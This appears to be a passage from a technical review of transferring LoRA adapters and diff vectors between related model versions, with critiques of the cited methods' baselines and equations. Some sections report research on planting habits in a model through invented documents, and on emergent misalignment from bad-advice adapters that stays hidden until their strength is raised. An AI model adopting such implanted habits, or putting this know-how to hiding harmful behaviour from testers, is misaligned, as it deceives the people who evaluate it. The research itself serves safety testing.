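The copied adapter performed best after the model was trained on news articles, although the model had received the most further training by then. Xu and colleagues suggest that news resembles Llama's original training data more than the other three kinds of text do. If they are right, the amount of further training does not reliably predict how well a copied adapter will perform.

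They then tried to improve the match by combining the old adapter with information about the model's update. In the notation used above, the combined adapter is

$$\alpha \tilde{D} + \beta P$$

Here α multiplies D̃, a low-rank approximation of the base model's own change, D, and β multiplies the old adapter, P. Neither coefficient multiplies the base model's weights, and this α is not the strength constant in the adapter's configuration.

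When Xu and colleagues describe their full method, they load this combination on the updated model, which already contains D. The result is W + D + αD̃ + βP, so a plain copy has α = 0 and β = 1. But they describe α = 1 and β = 1 as the naive sum, and they do not state which model they loaded it on in the preliminary tests. The two possibilities give the coefficients different meanings:

| α and β | Loaded on the updated model | Loaded on the original model |
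|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Plain copy | Old adapter on its own base |
| 1 and 1 | Update counted roughly twice, plus the adapter | Approximately a plain copy |
| 0.6 and 1.9 | Update at about 1.6 times its strength, adapter at 1.9 | Update at about 0.6 of its strength, adapter at 1.9 |

The preliminary tests used Llama 3.1 8B after further training on OpenOrca. On 20News, where the model sorts documents into 20 topics, accuracy rose from 35.6% with both coefficients at 1 to 77.2% with α = 0.6 and β = 1.9. On MMLU, it rose from 52.4% to 73.4% with α = 0.3 and β = 1.8.

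These results do not show gains over plain copying. If Xu and colleagues loaded the combination on the updated model, the lower scores come from applying the update roughly twice. If they loaded it on the original model, lowering α partly undid the update and brought the model closer to the one the adapter was made for.

Much of the improvement on 20News came from the stronger adapter. With α fixed at 1, raising β from 0.7 to 1.9 added 46.9 points, so accuracy at β = 1.9 must have been at least 46.9%, compared with 35.6% at β = 1. Someone with only the adapter file can tune β using the target model and some labelled questions, but changing α also requires D, and therefore the weights of both base models.

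The 77.2% calls for some caution because it is higher than the 76.1% to 76.6% that fully retrained adapters reached on the same task and update. Xu and colleagues also label the results "training performance", so they may have taken the measurement after some fine-tuning.

### From a pretrained model to its instruction-tuned version

Developers usually release both a pretrained model, which continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. Wu and colleagues found that training the instruction-tuned version directly often helps little or makes it worse, so they train the pretrained model and add the resulting weight change to the instruction-tuned one. Others do this for convenience. *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains adapters on the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and runs them on its instruction-tuned version so that the model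 keeps to the format of a multiple-choice test.

Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) independently tested the approach in *GIFT*, using rank-64 adapters trained on 2,000 worked maths solutions. The scores below are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Instruction-tuned model | Alone | With copied adapter | With directly trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.5 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
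| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 16.8 | 17.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3 | 38.0 | 21.2 |

The copied adapter beats the directly trained one by 5 to 17 points, but only because direct training did so much harm. The recovered share is not meaningful here because its denominator is negative. The directly trained adapters were also a weak baseline, since Ruan and colleagues used one learning rate for every model and trained for only about eight updates (one pass over 2,000 examples in batches of 256).

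Compared with the target model alone, which is the fairer baseline, the copied adapters gained at most 1.2 points on Llama and DeepSeek-Math. On Qwen2.5, they lowered the score at all six sizes tested, from 7.9 to 2.8 on the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and from 50.6 to 48.2 on the largest (32 billion). On medical questions, the copied adapter raised the average over three benchmarks from 62.6 to 65.1 on Llama 3.1 8B. All of that gain came from one benchmark, and scores on the other two fell by more than a point each.

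The losses on Qwen2.5 depend partly on what the adapter learned, as well as on the distance between the two models. Ruan and colleagues also trained an adapter with a modified objective, which weights each token of the worked solutions by the probability that the instruction-tuned model assigns to it. When they copied this adapter in the same way, Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.9, compared with 41.3 without an adapter. Both adapters were copied between the same two models, so the difference in their results comes from what they had learned. The ordinary adapter had probably learned patterns from the worked solutions that were worse than Qwen's own. The modified objective doesn't help someone who already has a finished adapter, because it needs the target model during training.

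Factual content transfers more completely. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained adapters on invented news articles, evaluation reports and other documents describing an AI model with a particular habit, such as promoting itself or showing unusual concern for animal welfare. On the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, the copied adapters raised belief in the documents' invented organisations and other entities from 25% to 98%, compared with 95% after direct training. On Llama 3.3 70B, belief rose from 39% to 98%, again slightly more than after direct training.

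The habits themselves transferred less well. On a 100-point scale of how strongly the model showed the habit, Qwen3-14B scored 24.5 alone, 53.6 with the copied adapter and 60.9 with the directly trained one, so the copied adapter recovered 80% of the gain from direct training. On Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were 27.2, 42.5 and 74.6, and the copied adapter recovered 32%. A copied adapter can therefore transfer what the documents state but lose much of the behaviour they were meant to produce.

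Copying the adapter also had fewer side effects. After direct training, Qwen3-14B gave a 53% probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, is real. The probability was 18% with the copied adapter and 3% with no adapter. Nutter and colleagues think direct training on documents interferes with what the model learned in instruction tuning.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Nutter and colleagues trained an adapter on each of several checkpoints (saved stages of training) of the open model OLMo-3-32B. They then loaded the adapters on the other checkpoints and measured how consistently the model preferred some items over others. On the final instruction-tuned checkpoint, the score was 61.3 without an adapter and 63.4 with the adapter from before instruction tuning. Adapters from later checkpoints reduced it to between 31.9 and 44.2, even though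 those checkpoints were closer to the final model. They also lowered scores on earlier instruction-tuned checkpoints, including some that came before the checkpoint the adapter was trained on.

Moving an adapter backwards, from a fine-tuned model to its base, matters when a company has built a private model by training an open one further. Someone with an adapter for the private model would load it on the open one. The algebra of the cross term is the same with the sign of D reversed, but most of the experiments copy adapters forwards.

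### Image adapters on community fine-tunes

Users of the open image generator Stable Diffusion publish many fine-tunes of it and routinely combine them with adapters made by other people. The best-documented example is an adapter that speeds up generation. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture over many steps. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *LCM-LoRA*, trained an adapter that reduces these to a few. They report that it works without further training on various fine-tunes, and together with other people's adapters.

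This fits the comparisons described earlier, in which the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.5 closely resembled those of two models derived from it. The adapter that Luo and colleagues call universal applies only to fine-tunes of a shared base. *A Unified Module for Accelerating STABLE-DIFFUSION* (2024) lists v1.5, SSD-1B and SDXL as separate models that the method applies to, and an adapter for v1.5 does not load directly on SDXL.

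An adapter that speeds up image generation is probably also a favourable case for transfer. A fine-tune mostly changes what the pictures look like, while this adapter changes how quickly the model produces them, so the two are less likely to conflict. Copying an adapter for one drawing style to a model fine-tuned for another is a harder test.

### How a failed copy shows

General benchmarks can miss a failed adapter transfer. When the copied maths adapter lowered Qwen2.5 7B's maths average by 3.3 points, the model's MMLU score changed by only 0.1 points and its instruction-following score rose by 0.7.

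In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) copied an adapter from Qwen2-7B to its successor, a larger change than most of those described here. The successor with the copied adapter scored 18.1% on yes/no questions. Answering yes or no at random would score about 50%, so the lower score suggests a problem with the form of the answers.

The most misleading failure occurs when an adapter seems to do nothing. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters on conversations containing bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adapters trained directly on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B produced misaligned answers 15% of the time with the medical data and 17% with the financial data. Adapters trained on the pretrained model and then loaded on the instruction-tuned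 one at normal strength produced misaligned answers 0.13% and 0% of the time, respectively.

The copied adapters produced misalignment when their strength was increased. The medical one reached 15.8% at three times its normal strength, and the financial one reached 12.2% at two and a half times. The model remained largely coherent at these settings, whereas the directly trained medical adapter made it noticeably less coherent at just 1.25 times normal strength. Undertraining does not explain why the copies were weak, because training for three times as long still produced no misalignment at normal strength.

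Nutter and colleagues saw this loss of strength with adapters trained on conversations but not with those trained on documents. Anyone who has the file can raise the adapter's strength, so testing a copied adapter only at normal strength cannot show that it is harmless.

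## Loading an adapter on the next version of its base model

When a developer releases a new version of a model, outsiders often can't find out how much further training it received or on what data. If the architecture stays the same, an old adapter loads without an error, so its owner may never notice the change. *Audit Before You Merge*, a study of combining adapters on Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, found silent version mismatches in public adapter collections, along with adapters whose weight changes were close to zero. Including these faulty adapters inflated the measured interference between adapters by about 10 percentage points.

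### The Qwen3-4B refresh

Chen and colleagues ran the clearest test of copying adapters to a developer's updated version of a model, moving personal adapters from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The task is to predict which of 15 tags a particular user would give a film, based on its description. The data come from LaMP, a public benchmark of personal histories, and cover 19 users with 92 to 251 films each. The main results exclude a twentieth user, whose 3,190 films would have made up 56% of all test items. The researchers split each user's films at random into four parts, trained on three and tested on the fourth, then rotated the parts so that every film was tested.

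Each personal adapter was trained in two stages. The first stage produced a general tagging adapter from 1,013 films tagged by other users. The second continued training that adapter on the user's own tags, so the finished adapter encodes both the general task and the user's taste. Another general adapter, trained for the new model, represents what a phone maker could ship without knowing the user.

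| Model and adapter | Accuracy | Change from before the refresh, with 95% interval | Formerly correct answers now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, personal adapter | 58.9% | | |
| New model, copied personal adapter | 51.6% | −7.2 (−9.5 to −5.2) | 23% |
| New model, general adapter | 44.5% | −14.3 (−19.6 to −9.6) | 37% |
| New model, retrained on the user's tags | 58.3% | −0.5 (−2.3 to +1.1) | 17% |

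Copying the adapter lowered accuracy for 18 of the 19 users. It lost 23% of answers, only 6 percentage points more than the 17% lost by retraining on the user's own tags.

With the general adapter as the lower reference, the recovered share is

$$\frac{51.6 - 44.5}{58.3 - 44.5} = \frac{7.1}{13.8} \approx 0.51$$

About half the benefit of personalisation therefore remained after the refresh, without any use of the old model. That is a poor result for the phone's owner, since retraining would recover nearly all of the benefit. It is also another counterexample to the strong form of the claim, that the file is useless without its base model. The copied adapter beat a general adapter trained directly on the new model by 7.1 points.

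The 51% may understate how much of the personal taste survived, because the copied adapter also contains the old general tagging skill, which the refresh could have damaged too. Loading the old general adapter on the new model would have separated the two losses, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing this.

Chen and colleagues point out that Qwen's new position encoding alters the adapter's inputs. The encoding may also interfere with the adapter's output. The adapter modifies the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to decide which earlier words matter. The model combines these vectors with position information before comparing them, so the same adapter output can produce different attention even where the layer's input has hardly changed. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new encoding. It also doesn't test the adapter at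 higher strength, which made a large difference to some of the adapters that Nutter and colleagues copied.

The old adapter was also no help as a starting point for new training. When Chen and colleagues retrained from the copied adapter instead of the new general one, final accuracy was 1.0 points lower, or 5.1 points lower with distillation.

### Copying only the parts that fit

The whole adapter file loads on the refreshed Qwen model, but only part of the adapter was copied from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. On film tagging, Phi-4-mini scored 26.3% alone, and the partial copy added only 0.3 points. Retraining raised the score to 57.2%, a gain of 30.9 points, so the copy recovered about 1% of that gain. A general adapter trained on Phi-4-mini reached 43.3%.

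The near-total loss may have occurred because the copied parts don't work without the attention parts they were trained with, which no longer fit. Or the new model's activations may differ too much from the old model's for the copied parts to respond correctly. Deleting the same attention parts from the adapter on the old Phi model would test the first explanation. If most of the accuracy survived, the missing parts could not be the main cause. Chen and colleagues don't report this test. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the vocabulary grew sixfold and the attention heads changed, which suggests that the new model had much more than a light round of further training. The partial copy was again a worse starting point than a new general adapter, by 4.5 points for retraining and 4.1 for distillation.

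### Copying compared with converting

*On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared copying an adapter unchanged with Cross-LoRA and ProLoRA, two methods that convert an adapter's weights without further training. Between related base models, copying consistently did better than these methods. Success depended on how similar the two base models' weights were.

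The study also found that performance on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, held up fairly well after the move, while machine translation got substantially worse. This fits the earlier concern that scoring fixed answers can miss damage that appears when a model has to write.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced ProLoRA, partly supports this. It deals mainly with image generators, but an appendix tests two writing tasks, including summarisation. Directly trained, converted and copied adapters differed only slightly in their scores. If a copied adapter already performs about as well as a directly trained one, a conversion method has little to improve. These results are harder to reconcile with the losses in translation. The models in the appendix may have been more similar to each other, or the tasks may have been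 easier to transfer than translation. The Qwen test doesn't settle this, because film tagging lost 7.2 points even though it has a fixed set of answers.

### Adding a full diff vector between versions

The largest gains from moving weight changes between a developer's versions involve much bigger files than adapters. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the instruction-tuned version of a Llama model and subtracted the weights of its pretrained version. The result is a *diff vector*, the full change that fine-tuning made to every weight. They then added it to the pretrained version of a different Llama release, with no further training:

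$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{target}} + (W_{\text{source, tuned}} - W_{\text{source}})$$

They did this in both directions between Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | 3.0 alone | 3.0 with the diff vector from 3.1 | 3.0 Instruct | 3.1 alone | 3.1 with the diff vector from 3.0 | 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 55.6 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
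| MATH (competition maths) | 17.3 | 44.7 | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.7 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 22.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 66.7 | 70.0 | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 34.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

The recovered share is misleading here. On MATH, for example, the older diff vector recovers only 34% of the gain that Llama 3.1 gets from its own instruction tuning. The two pretrained models score within 2 points of each other on every benchmark, but their instruction-tuned versions differ by 21.5 points on MATH. Meta's tuning must have improved between the releases, and the older diff vector can't contain that improvement.

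Comparing each result with the model the diff vector came from is more informative. Llama 3.1 with the older diff vector scored within 1.3 points of Llama 3.0 Instruct on five benchmarks and 6.7 points above it on IFEval, so the old tuning transferred largely intact, including its weaknesses. Llama 3.0 with the newer diff vector scored below Llama 3.1 Instruct on all six benchmarks, by 0.8 to 5.6 points.

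The backward transfer is still the more striking of the two, because Llama 3.0 with the newer diff vector scored 15.9 points higher on MATH than Llama 3.0 Instruct, Meta's own tuned version. Adding a newer model's weight change to an older open model can therefore improve it more than its developer's own tuning did. That counts against the weak form of the claim, at least for full diff vectors between models this closely related. Nobody needed the transfer in this case, since Llama 3.1 Instruct is public and better than either combination on most of the benchmarks.

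The ARC scores also make the multiple-choice result in *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines* look less impressive. Llama 3.1 scores 79.2% before instruction tuning and 83.8% after, so if a transferred weight change lost its entire effect, the score would fall by only 4.6 points.

Lin and colleagues repeated the backward test with Tülu 3, which other researchers built from Llama 3.1 in several stages, ending with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That last stage raised GSM8K accuracy on Llama 3.1 from 84.1% to 87.9%. Llama 3.0 scored 81.1% with the diff vector from before the stage and 85.1% with the one from after it, so the gain transferred. On MATH, accuracy rose by 1.0 point on Llama 3.1 but fell by 0.5 points on Llama 3.0. The differences are small and the runs were not repeated, but the results are some evidence that gains from reinforcement learning can also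 transfer to an older base model.

The closest case to an ordinary adapter is a test on three languages. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples each of Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each diff vector to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a translated version of MMLU, the Turkish score rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same as the tuned Llama 3.0. Malagasy rose from 27.6% to 32.3%. Sinhala fell slightly, from 33.0% to 32.3%, but Llama 3.1 had already scored higher than the tuned Llama 3.0 before the diff vector was added. The test didn't include a Llama 3.1 trained directly on the same examples, so we can't calculate what share of the gain from direct training the transfer recovers. The Malagasy and Sinhala scores are also not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

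### When a diff vector transfers

To find out what makes the difference, Lin and colleagues used five saved checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 7B as if they were successive releases. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from general training on web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from a second stage, 6,000 and 12,000 steps in, with better web text and more material on science and maths. They fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples and added the resulting diff vectors to the other checkpoints. Some of the GSM8K scores were:

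| Diff vector from | Added to | Target alone | With the diff vector | Target fine-tuned directly | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 116% |
| Checkpoint 5 | Checkpoint 4 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 75% |
| Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 5 | 65.5 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 48% |
| Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | 24.4 | 39.8 | 60.4 | 43% |
| Checkpoint 5 | Checkpoint 3 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 60.4 | −1% |
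| Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 75.5 | Loss of 45.9 points |

The number of training steps between checkpoints poorly predicts these results. The diff vector recovers 43% of the gain when moved between checkpoints 2 and 3, which are 329,000 steps apart, but moving it back from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 3, a gap of only 6,000 steps, lowers the score from 24.4% to 22.6%. The change of training data between the two stages evidently mattered more than the amount of training. Xu and colleagues similarly found that the success of copied adapters depended on the kind of text the model had been trained on in between.

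The backward failures also have a second cause. The second training stage raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.4% to 65.5% before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning checkpoint 5 then added only 10 points. The diff vector contains at most what that fine-tuning added, so it can't transfer the maths that checkpoint 5 had already learned to checkpoint 3. An adapter trained on a strong model has the same limit.

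A broader diff vector did transfer across the same boundary. Lin and colleagues added the weight changes from the full instruction tuning of the finished OLMo 2 7B to checkpoint 3. Instruction following rose by 52.6 points, exactly as much as on the finished model. GSM8K accuracy rose by 15.8 points, compared with 18.1 on the finished model, but reached only 40.2% instead of 85.3% because checkpoint 3 started much lower. A target model can also be too weak to benefit at all. The same diff vector lowered one early checkpoint's MMLU score from 25.0% to 1.4%. A score that far below random guessing suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in a usable form.

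Lin and colleagues conclude from the checkpoint tests that stronger target models make better use of a transferred diff vector. They also conclude that transfer works best when the two models are *linearly connected*, meaning that no model on the straight line between their weights performs much worse.

The evidence can't separate the first conclusion, about strength, from the second, about closeness, because the two strongest checkpoints are also the two that shared the second stage of training. Diff vectors from checkpoints 1 and 2 cut the strong checkpoints' scores by 37 to 48 points, so strength alone isn't enough. The second conclusion is more plausible, but it was inferred from which transfers succeeded, so it doesn't yet provide a way to predict success. Anyone with both base models could test for a connection directly by averaging their weights in various proportions and measuring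 how the mixtures perform.

### From a diff vector to an adapter

Adding a diff vector and copying an adapter are mathematically the same operation. Both add a fixed change to the target's weights, and the cross terms between that change and the model's update have the same form. An adapter's product BA, scaled by α/r, is a diff vector with a rank of at most r in the matrices it covers and zeros everywhere else. Making a diff vector requires the weights of both the tuned and the untuned source model, but adding it requires neither, so someone who received only the diff vector could have produced every combination in the Llama table.

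A diff vector for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB in 16-bit precision, while adapters usually take tens or hundreds of megabytes. A diff vector can also change the vectors for individual vocabulary entries and other weights that most adapters leave alone. In a layer with 4,000 coordinates, it can use up to 4,000 independent directions, while a rank-16 adapter can use only 16. If a model update disturbs some of the directions a diff vector depends on, the others may still work, whereas an adapter has fewer others to rely on.

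That last point is a guess, and the opposite could also be true, since a change confined to a few directions leaves fewer places for a conflict. An easy test would be to reduce the Llama diff vectors to their 16 strongest directions in each matrix before adding them. Lin and colleagues used full diff vectors throughout. Their results show that a weight change from one release can remain useful on another, including an older one, but they don't show what share of a small adapter's effect will survive. The Qwen test and the copying experiments by Khan and colleagues, who used real adapters, are better evidence on that.

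### Why the diff vectors seemed to do better

The Llama results look like a success and the Qwen result like a failure partly because their baselines differ. Lin and colleagues measure the Llama gains over a pretrained model without instruction tuning, which does badly on most of their benchmarks. The baseline for Qwen's 51% is a model that already has a general tagging adapter.

Chen and colleagues give no score for the refreshed Qwen model without an adapter, but two related models suggest a range. The old Qwen3-4B scored 28.4% without one in a separate test on 20 users, and Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.3% on the main test. If the refreshed model falls in that range, the copied adapter recovered 72% to 78% of the full gain from retraining. Llama 3.1 with the older diff vector recovered a similar share on GSM8K, 78%, measured from the same kind of starting point.

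The averages for Llama may also hide the sort of damage that Chen and colleagues looked for. In the Qwen test, 23% of the formerly correct answers became wrong, which alone would have lowered accuracy by about 13.5 points. The average fell by only 7.2 points, so answers that changed from wrong to right must have offset about 6 points. Lin and colleagues report average scores, not how many individual answers changed. A diff vector could likewise change many answers with little effect on the average.

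The kind of training that the weight change encodes probably matters too. Instruction tuning teaches broad habits, such as answering in the requested form, which a model can keep even if the change no longer fits exactly. A personal tagging adapter has to choose between close alternatives for one user, such as "dark comedy" and "violence", and a small error in the two tags' scores is enough to reverse the answer. The Turkish result is some evidence against this explanation, because that diff vector transferred a narrower kind of training between two instruction-tuned models and kept its full effect.

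The remaining possibility is that the Qwen refresh changed the model's weights more than the update from Llama 3.0 to 3.1 did. *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines* found that transfer depended on weight similarity, which gives some reason to expect a larger loss after a larger change. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report how far apart their models' weights are, but all of these models are public, so anyone could measure this without training anything.

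## Converting adapter weights to fit a different model

Copying an adapter is impossible when the two models' layers have different widths. When the widths match but the models' internal coordinates have diverged, a copied adapter loses part of its effect. Weight mapping is meant to solve both problems by computing a new adapter from the old one and the weights of the two base models. It needs no text or training, although one method, LoRASuite, adds a short round of tuning at the end. Most of these methods rely on the singular value decomposition.

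### Singular directions and projection

The singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, pairs each of a weight matrix's input directions with an output direction and a strength, which is the factor by which the matrix stretches an input in that input direction. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the strongest input direction is (1, 0), with a strength of 3, and the other is (0, 1), with a strength of 1.

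These directions make it possible to *project* an adapter. If the columns of U hold some of a matrix's output directions, then UUᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies along them and removes the rest. An adapter's weight change, written ΔW from here on, has an output side and an input side, so projecting it takes a matrix on each side:

$$\Delta W' = UU^\top\, \Delta W\, VV^\top$$

If U and V contain every direction, UUᵀ and VVᵀ are both the identity matrix, and the projection leaves ΔW unchanged. With fewer directions, it removes part of ΔW. The method is seriously limited because it never turns one direction into another. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the adapter responded to the direction (1, 0), but the separately trained model represented the concept as (0, 1), so the row A = (1, 0) would have to become (0, 1). If (0, 1) is also that model's strongest input direction, projecting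 A onto it gives (0, 0), and projecting A onto both directions gives (1, 0) again.

### LoRA-X: training an adapter to survive projection

Farhadzadeh and colleagues deal with this limit by changing how the adapter is trained. A LoRA-X adapter has the form

$$\Delta W_s = \tilde U_s\, \Delta\Sigma\, \tilde V_s^\top$$

Here Ũ and Ṽ hold the source matrix's strongest directions (320 in most of the experiments) and stay frozen. Training changes only the diagonal entries of ΔΣ, so the adapter can strengthen or weaken what the source layer already does, but it can't connect an input direction to a new output direction. Its file is 0.16 MB, compared with 34 MB for an ordinary rank-32 adapter on the same image model.

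To move the adapter, Farhadzadeh and colleagues match each target layer with a similar source layer, leave out target layers that have no good match, and project the rest onto the target's singular directions:

$$\Delta W_t = U_t U_t^\top\, \Delta W_s\, V_t V_t^\top$$

The simplified code for LoRA-X keeps all the directions that the decomposition returns. For a square matrix, the projection is then the identity and leaves the adapter unchanged. If the full program does the same, LoRA-X copies the adapter's square matrices into matched layers, and its success depends more on how the adapter was trained than on the projection.

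The LoRA-X tables lacked scores for the target model without an adapter. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, a later paper by the same four researchers, reports some of them for the same styles and several of the same models. The scores below measure image quality and fit to the prompt. BlueFire is a style built around blue flames, and SD Efficient is a pruned version of Stable Diffusion v1.5.

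| Style and target | No adapter | Transferred LoRA-X | LoRA-X trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueFire on Realistic Vision | 0.279 | 0.332 | 0.331 |
| BlueFire on SD Efficient | 0.238 | 0.307 | 0.296 |
| Paintings on SD Efficient | 0.284 | 0.292 | 0.298 |
| Origami on SSD-1B | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.244 |

If both papers scored their images the same way, the BlueFire adapters transferred completely. The origami result is much less convincing, because the transferred adapter scored almost the same as no adapter. Farhadzadeh and colleagues count this as a gain of nearly 10% over direct training, but direct training had lowered the score, perhaps because the measure penalises images that look like folded paper.

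Ordinary adapters did badly under the same projection. A rank-32 BlueFire adapter trained directly on SD Efficient scored 0.315, while one projected from Stable Diffusion v1.5 scored 0.247. The score with no adapter was 0.238, so the projected adapter recovered about 11% of the gain from direct training.

Farhadzadeh and colleagues also tried a shortcut that attached the 320 trained numbers directly to the target's own singular directions, as U_t ΔΣ V_tᵀ. On SD Efficient this scored 0.124, far worse than no adapter. The shortcut assumes that the tenth-strongest direction in one model has the same function as the tenth-strongest in the other, but a small change in the weights can reorder them. Between SDXL and SSD-1B, the shortcut scored 0.296 and the projection 0.300, so how much the shortcut hurts the score depends on the pair of models.

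The only LoRA-X test on text moved an adapter between two checkpoints of the small language model TinyLlama. The transferred adapter's output shared 98.7% of its words with the reference texts, compared with 93.5% for a directly trained adapter. Overlap that high is hard to believe for unseen prompts, so the adapters may have been tested on their training texts. The test also lacked a score for TinyLlama without an adapter.

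### ProLoRA: splitting an ordinary adapter

LoRA-X can't help someone who already has an ordinary adapter. ProLoRA is meant for that case. It first splits the adapter's weight change into two parts:

$$\Delta W_{s,\parallel} = U_s U_s^\top\, \Delta W_s\, V_s V_s^\top \qquad \Delta W_{s,\perp} = U_{s\perp} U_{s\perp}^\top\, \Delta W_s\, V_{s\perp} V_{s\perp}^\top$$

U_s and V_s hold the directions that the source matrix uses. U_s⊥ and V_s⊥ hold the remaining directions, its *null space*, where the stretch is zero. ProLoRA then projects each part onto the corresponding directions of the target matrix and adds the results:

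$$\Delta W_t = U_t U_t^\top\, \Delta W_{s,\parallel}\, V_t V_t^\top + U_{t\perp} U_{t\perp}^\top\, \Delta W_{s,\perp}\, V_{t\perp} V_{t\perp}^\top$$

The paper prints VᵀV instead of VVᵀ, which must be a typo because the shapes don't fit. More importantly, the split leaves out two mixed terms, in which one side of the change lies in the null space and the other does not, so the two parts may not add up to the original adapter.

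The result also depends on which directions count as having zero stretch. Trained weight matrices usually have full rank, which means they use every direction on their shorter side. The second (null-space) part is then zero. If the matrix is also square, the first part is the whole adapter and ProLoRA reduces to copying. Yet the paper reports null-space parts with norms of up to 5, against up to 3 for the other part. The code must have either counted stretches below some cut-off that the paper doesn't give as zero, or split the adapter differently from the printed equations.

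The program worked well in one careful comparison. The researchers moved an origami-style adapter from SDXL to SSD-1B and measured how much the style of its images differed from the style of images made with a directly trained adapter. A distance of zero would mean a perfect match.

| Adapter on SSD-1B | Distance in style | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0% |
| Copied without matching layers | 0.197 | 18% |
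| Copied into the most similar layers | 0.166 | 31% |
| ProLoRA without the null-space part | 0.134 | 44% |
| ProLoRA | 0.025 | 90% |

This is the strongest result for any projection method because it includes results for both the target model alone and a plain copy of the adapter, but it covers only one style and one pair of models. On two models derived from Stable Diffusion v1.5, ProLoRA closed 27% to 68% of the gap for three styles.

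Copying did better with adapters that teach a model a particular object, such as someone's dog. On a measure of similarity to the real object, SSD-1B scored 0.352 alone, 0.475 with the copied adapter, 0.501 with ProLoRA and 0.539 with direct training. Copying therefore recovered 66% of the gain from direct training, and ProLoRA recovered 80%. On a second similarity measure, they recovered 88% and 96%.

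A converted adapter also saved training time. Training that started from ProLoRA's output reached an object score of 0.524 after 250 steps. Training from random values had reached only 0.368 by then and needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.539. In the phone upgrades that Chen and colleagues studied, a copied adapter was a poor starting point, but they compared it with a general adapter already trained for the new model, which is a much better starting point than random values.

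Repeated conversion can add errors. When the researchers converted the origami adapter from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to Realistic Vision and then to SD Efficient, instead of directly to SD Efficient, the distance in style rose from 0.0025 to 0.0045. The extra step made almost no difference for the other two styles.

On text, ProLoRA recovered the small losses from copying. For transfer between the two TinyLlama checkpoints, the word-overlap score on short generated descriptions was 76.9 with direct training, 76.8 with ProLoRA and 74.8 with copying. On dialogue summaries, direct training and ProLoRA both scored 28.3, and copying scored 26.2. But in the later ICML study of trivial baselines, copying did better than ProLoRA between related models, so the two TinyLlama results are not enough to recommend conversion for language models.

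### What Cross-LoRA's equations compute

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, made a more ambitious claim, that projection can move adapters between separate families of language models without data or training. Their method takes the 320 strongest directions of the source matrix and of the target matrix. It then looks for a matrix P that turns the source's directions into the target's:

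$$\hat P_U = \arg\min_P \lVert P U_s - U_t \rVert_F^2 \qquad \tilde U_s = \hat P_U U_s$$

It does the same on the input side to get Ṽ_s, and finally projects the adapter:

$$\Delta W_t = Q_U\, \Delta W_s\, Q_V, \qquad Q_U = \tilde U_s \tilde U_s^\top, \quad Q_V = \tilde V_s \tilde V_s^\top$$

As printed, the alignment step has a trivial solution. The columns of U_s are perpendicular and have length 1, so U_sᵀU_s is the identity. If P = U_tU_sᵀ, then

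$$P U_s = U_t U_s^\top U_s = U_t$$

The error is exactly zero, and the "aligned" source directions are simply the target's own. This happens for any two matrices, even random ones, so the perfect fit reveals nothing about how similar the models are. Replacing Ũ_s with U_t and Ṽ_s with V_t in the projection gives

$$\Delta W_t = U_t U_t^\top\, \Delta W_s\, V_t V_t^\top$$

The source model's weights no longer appear in the calculation. When the matrices have the same shape, the method amounts to copying the adapter and then deleting everything outside the target's 320 strongest directions.

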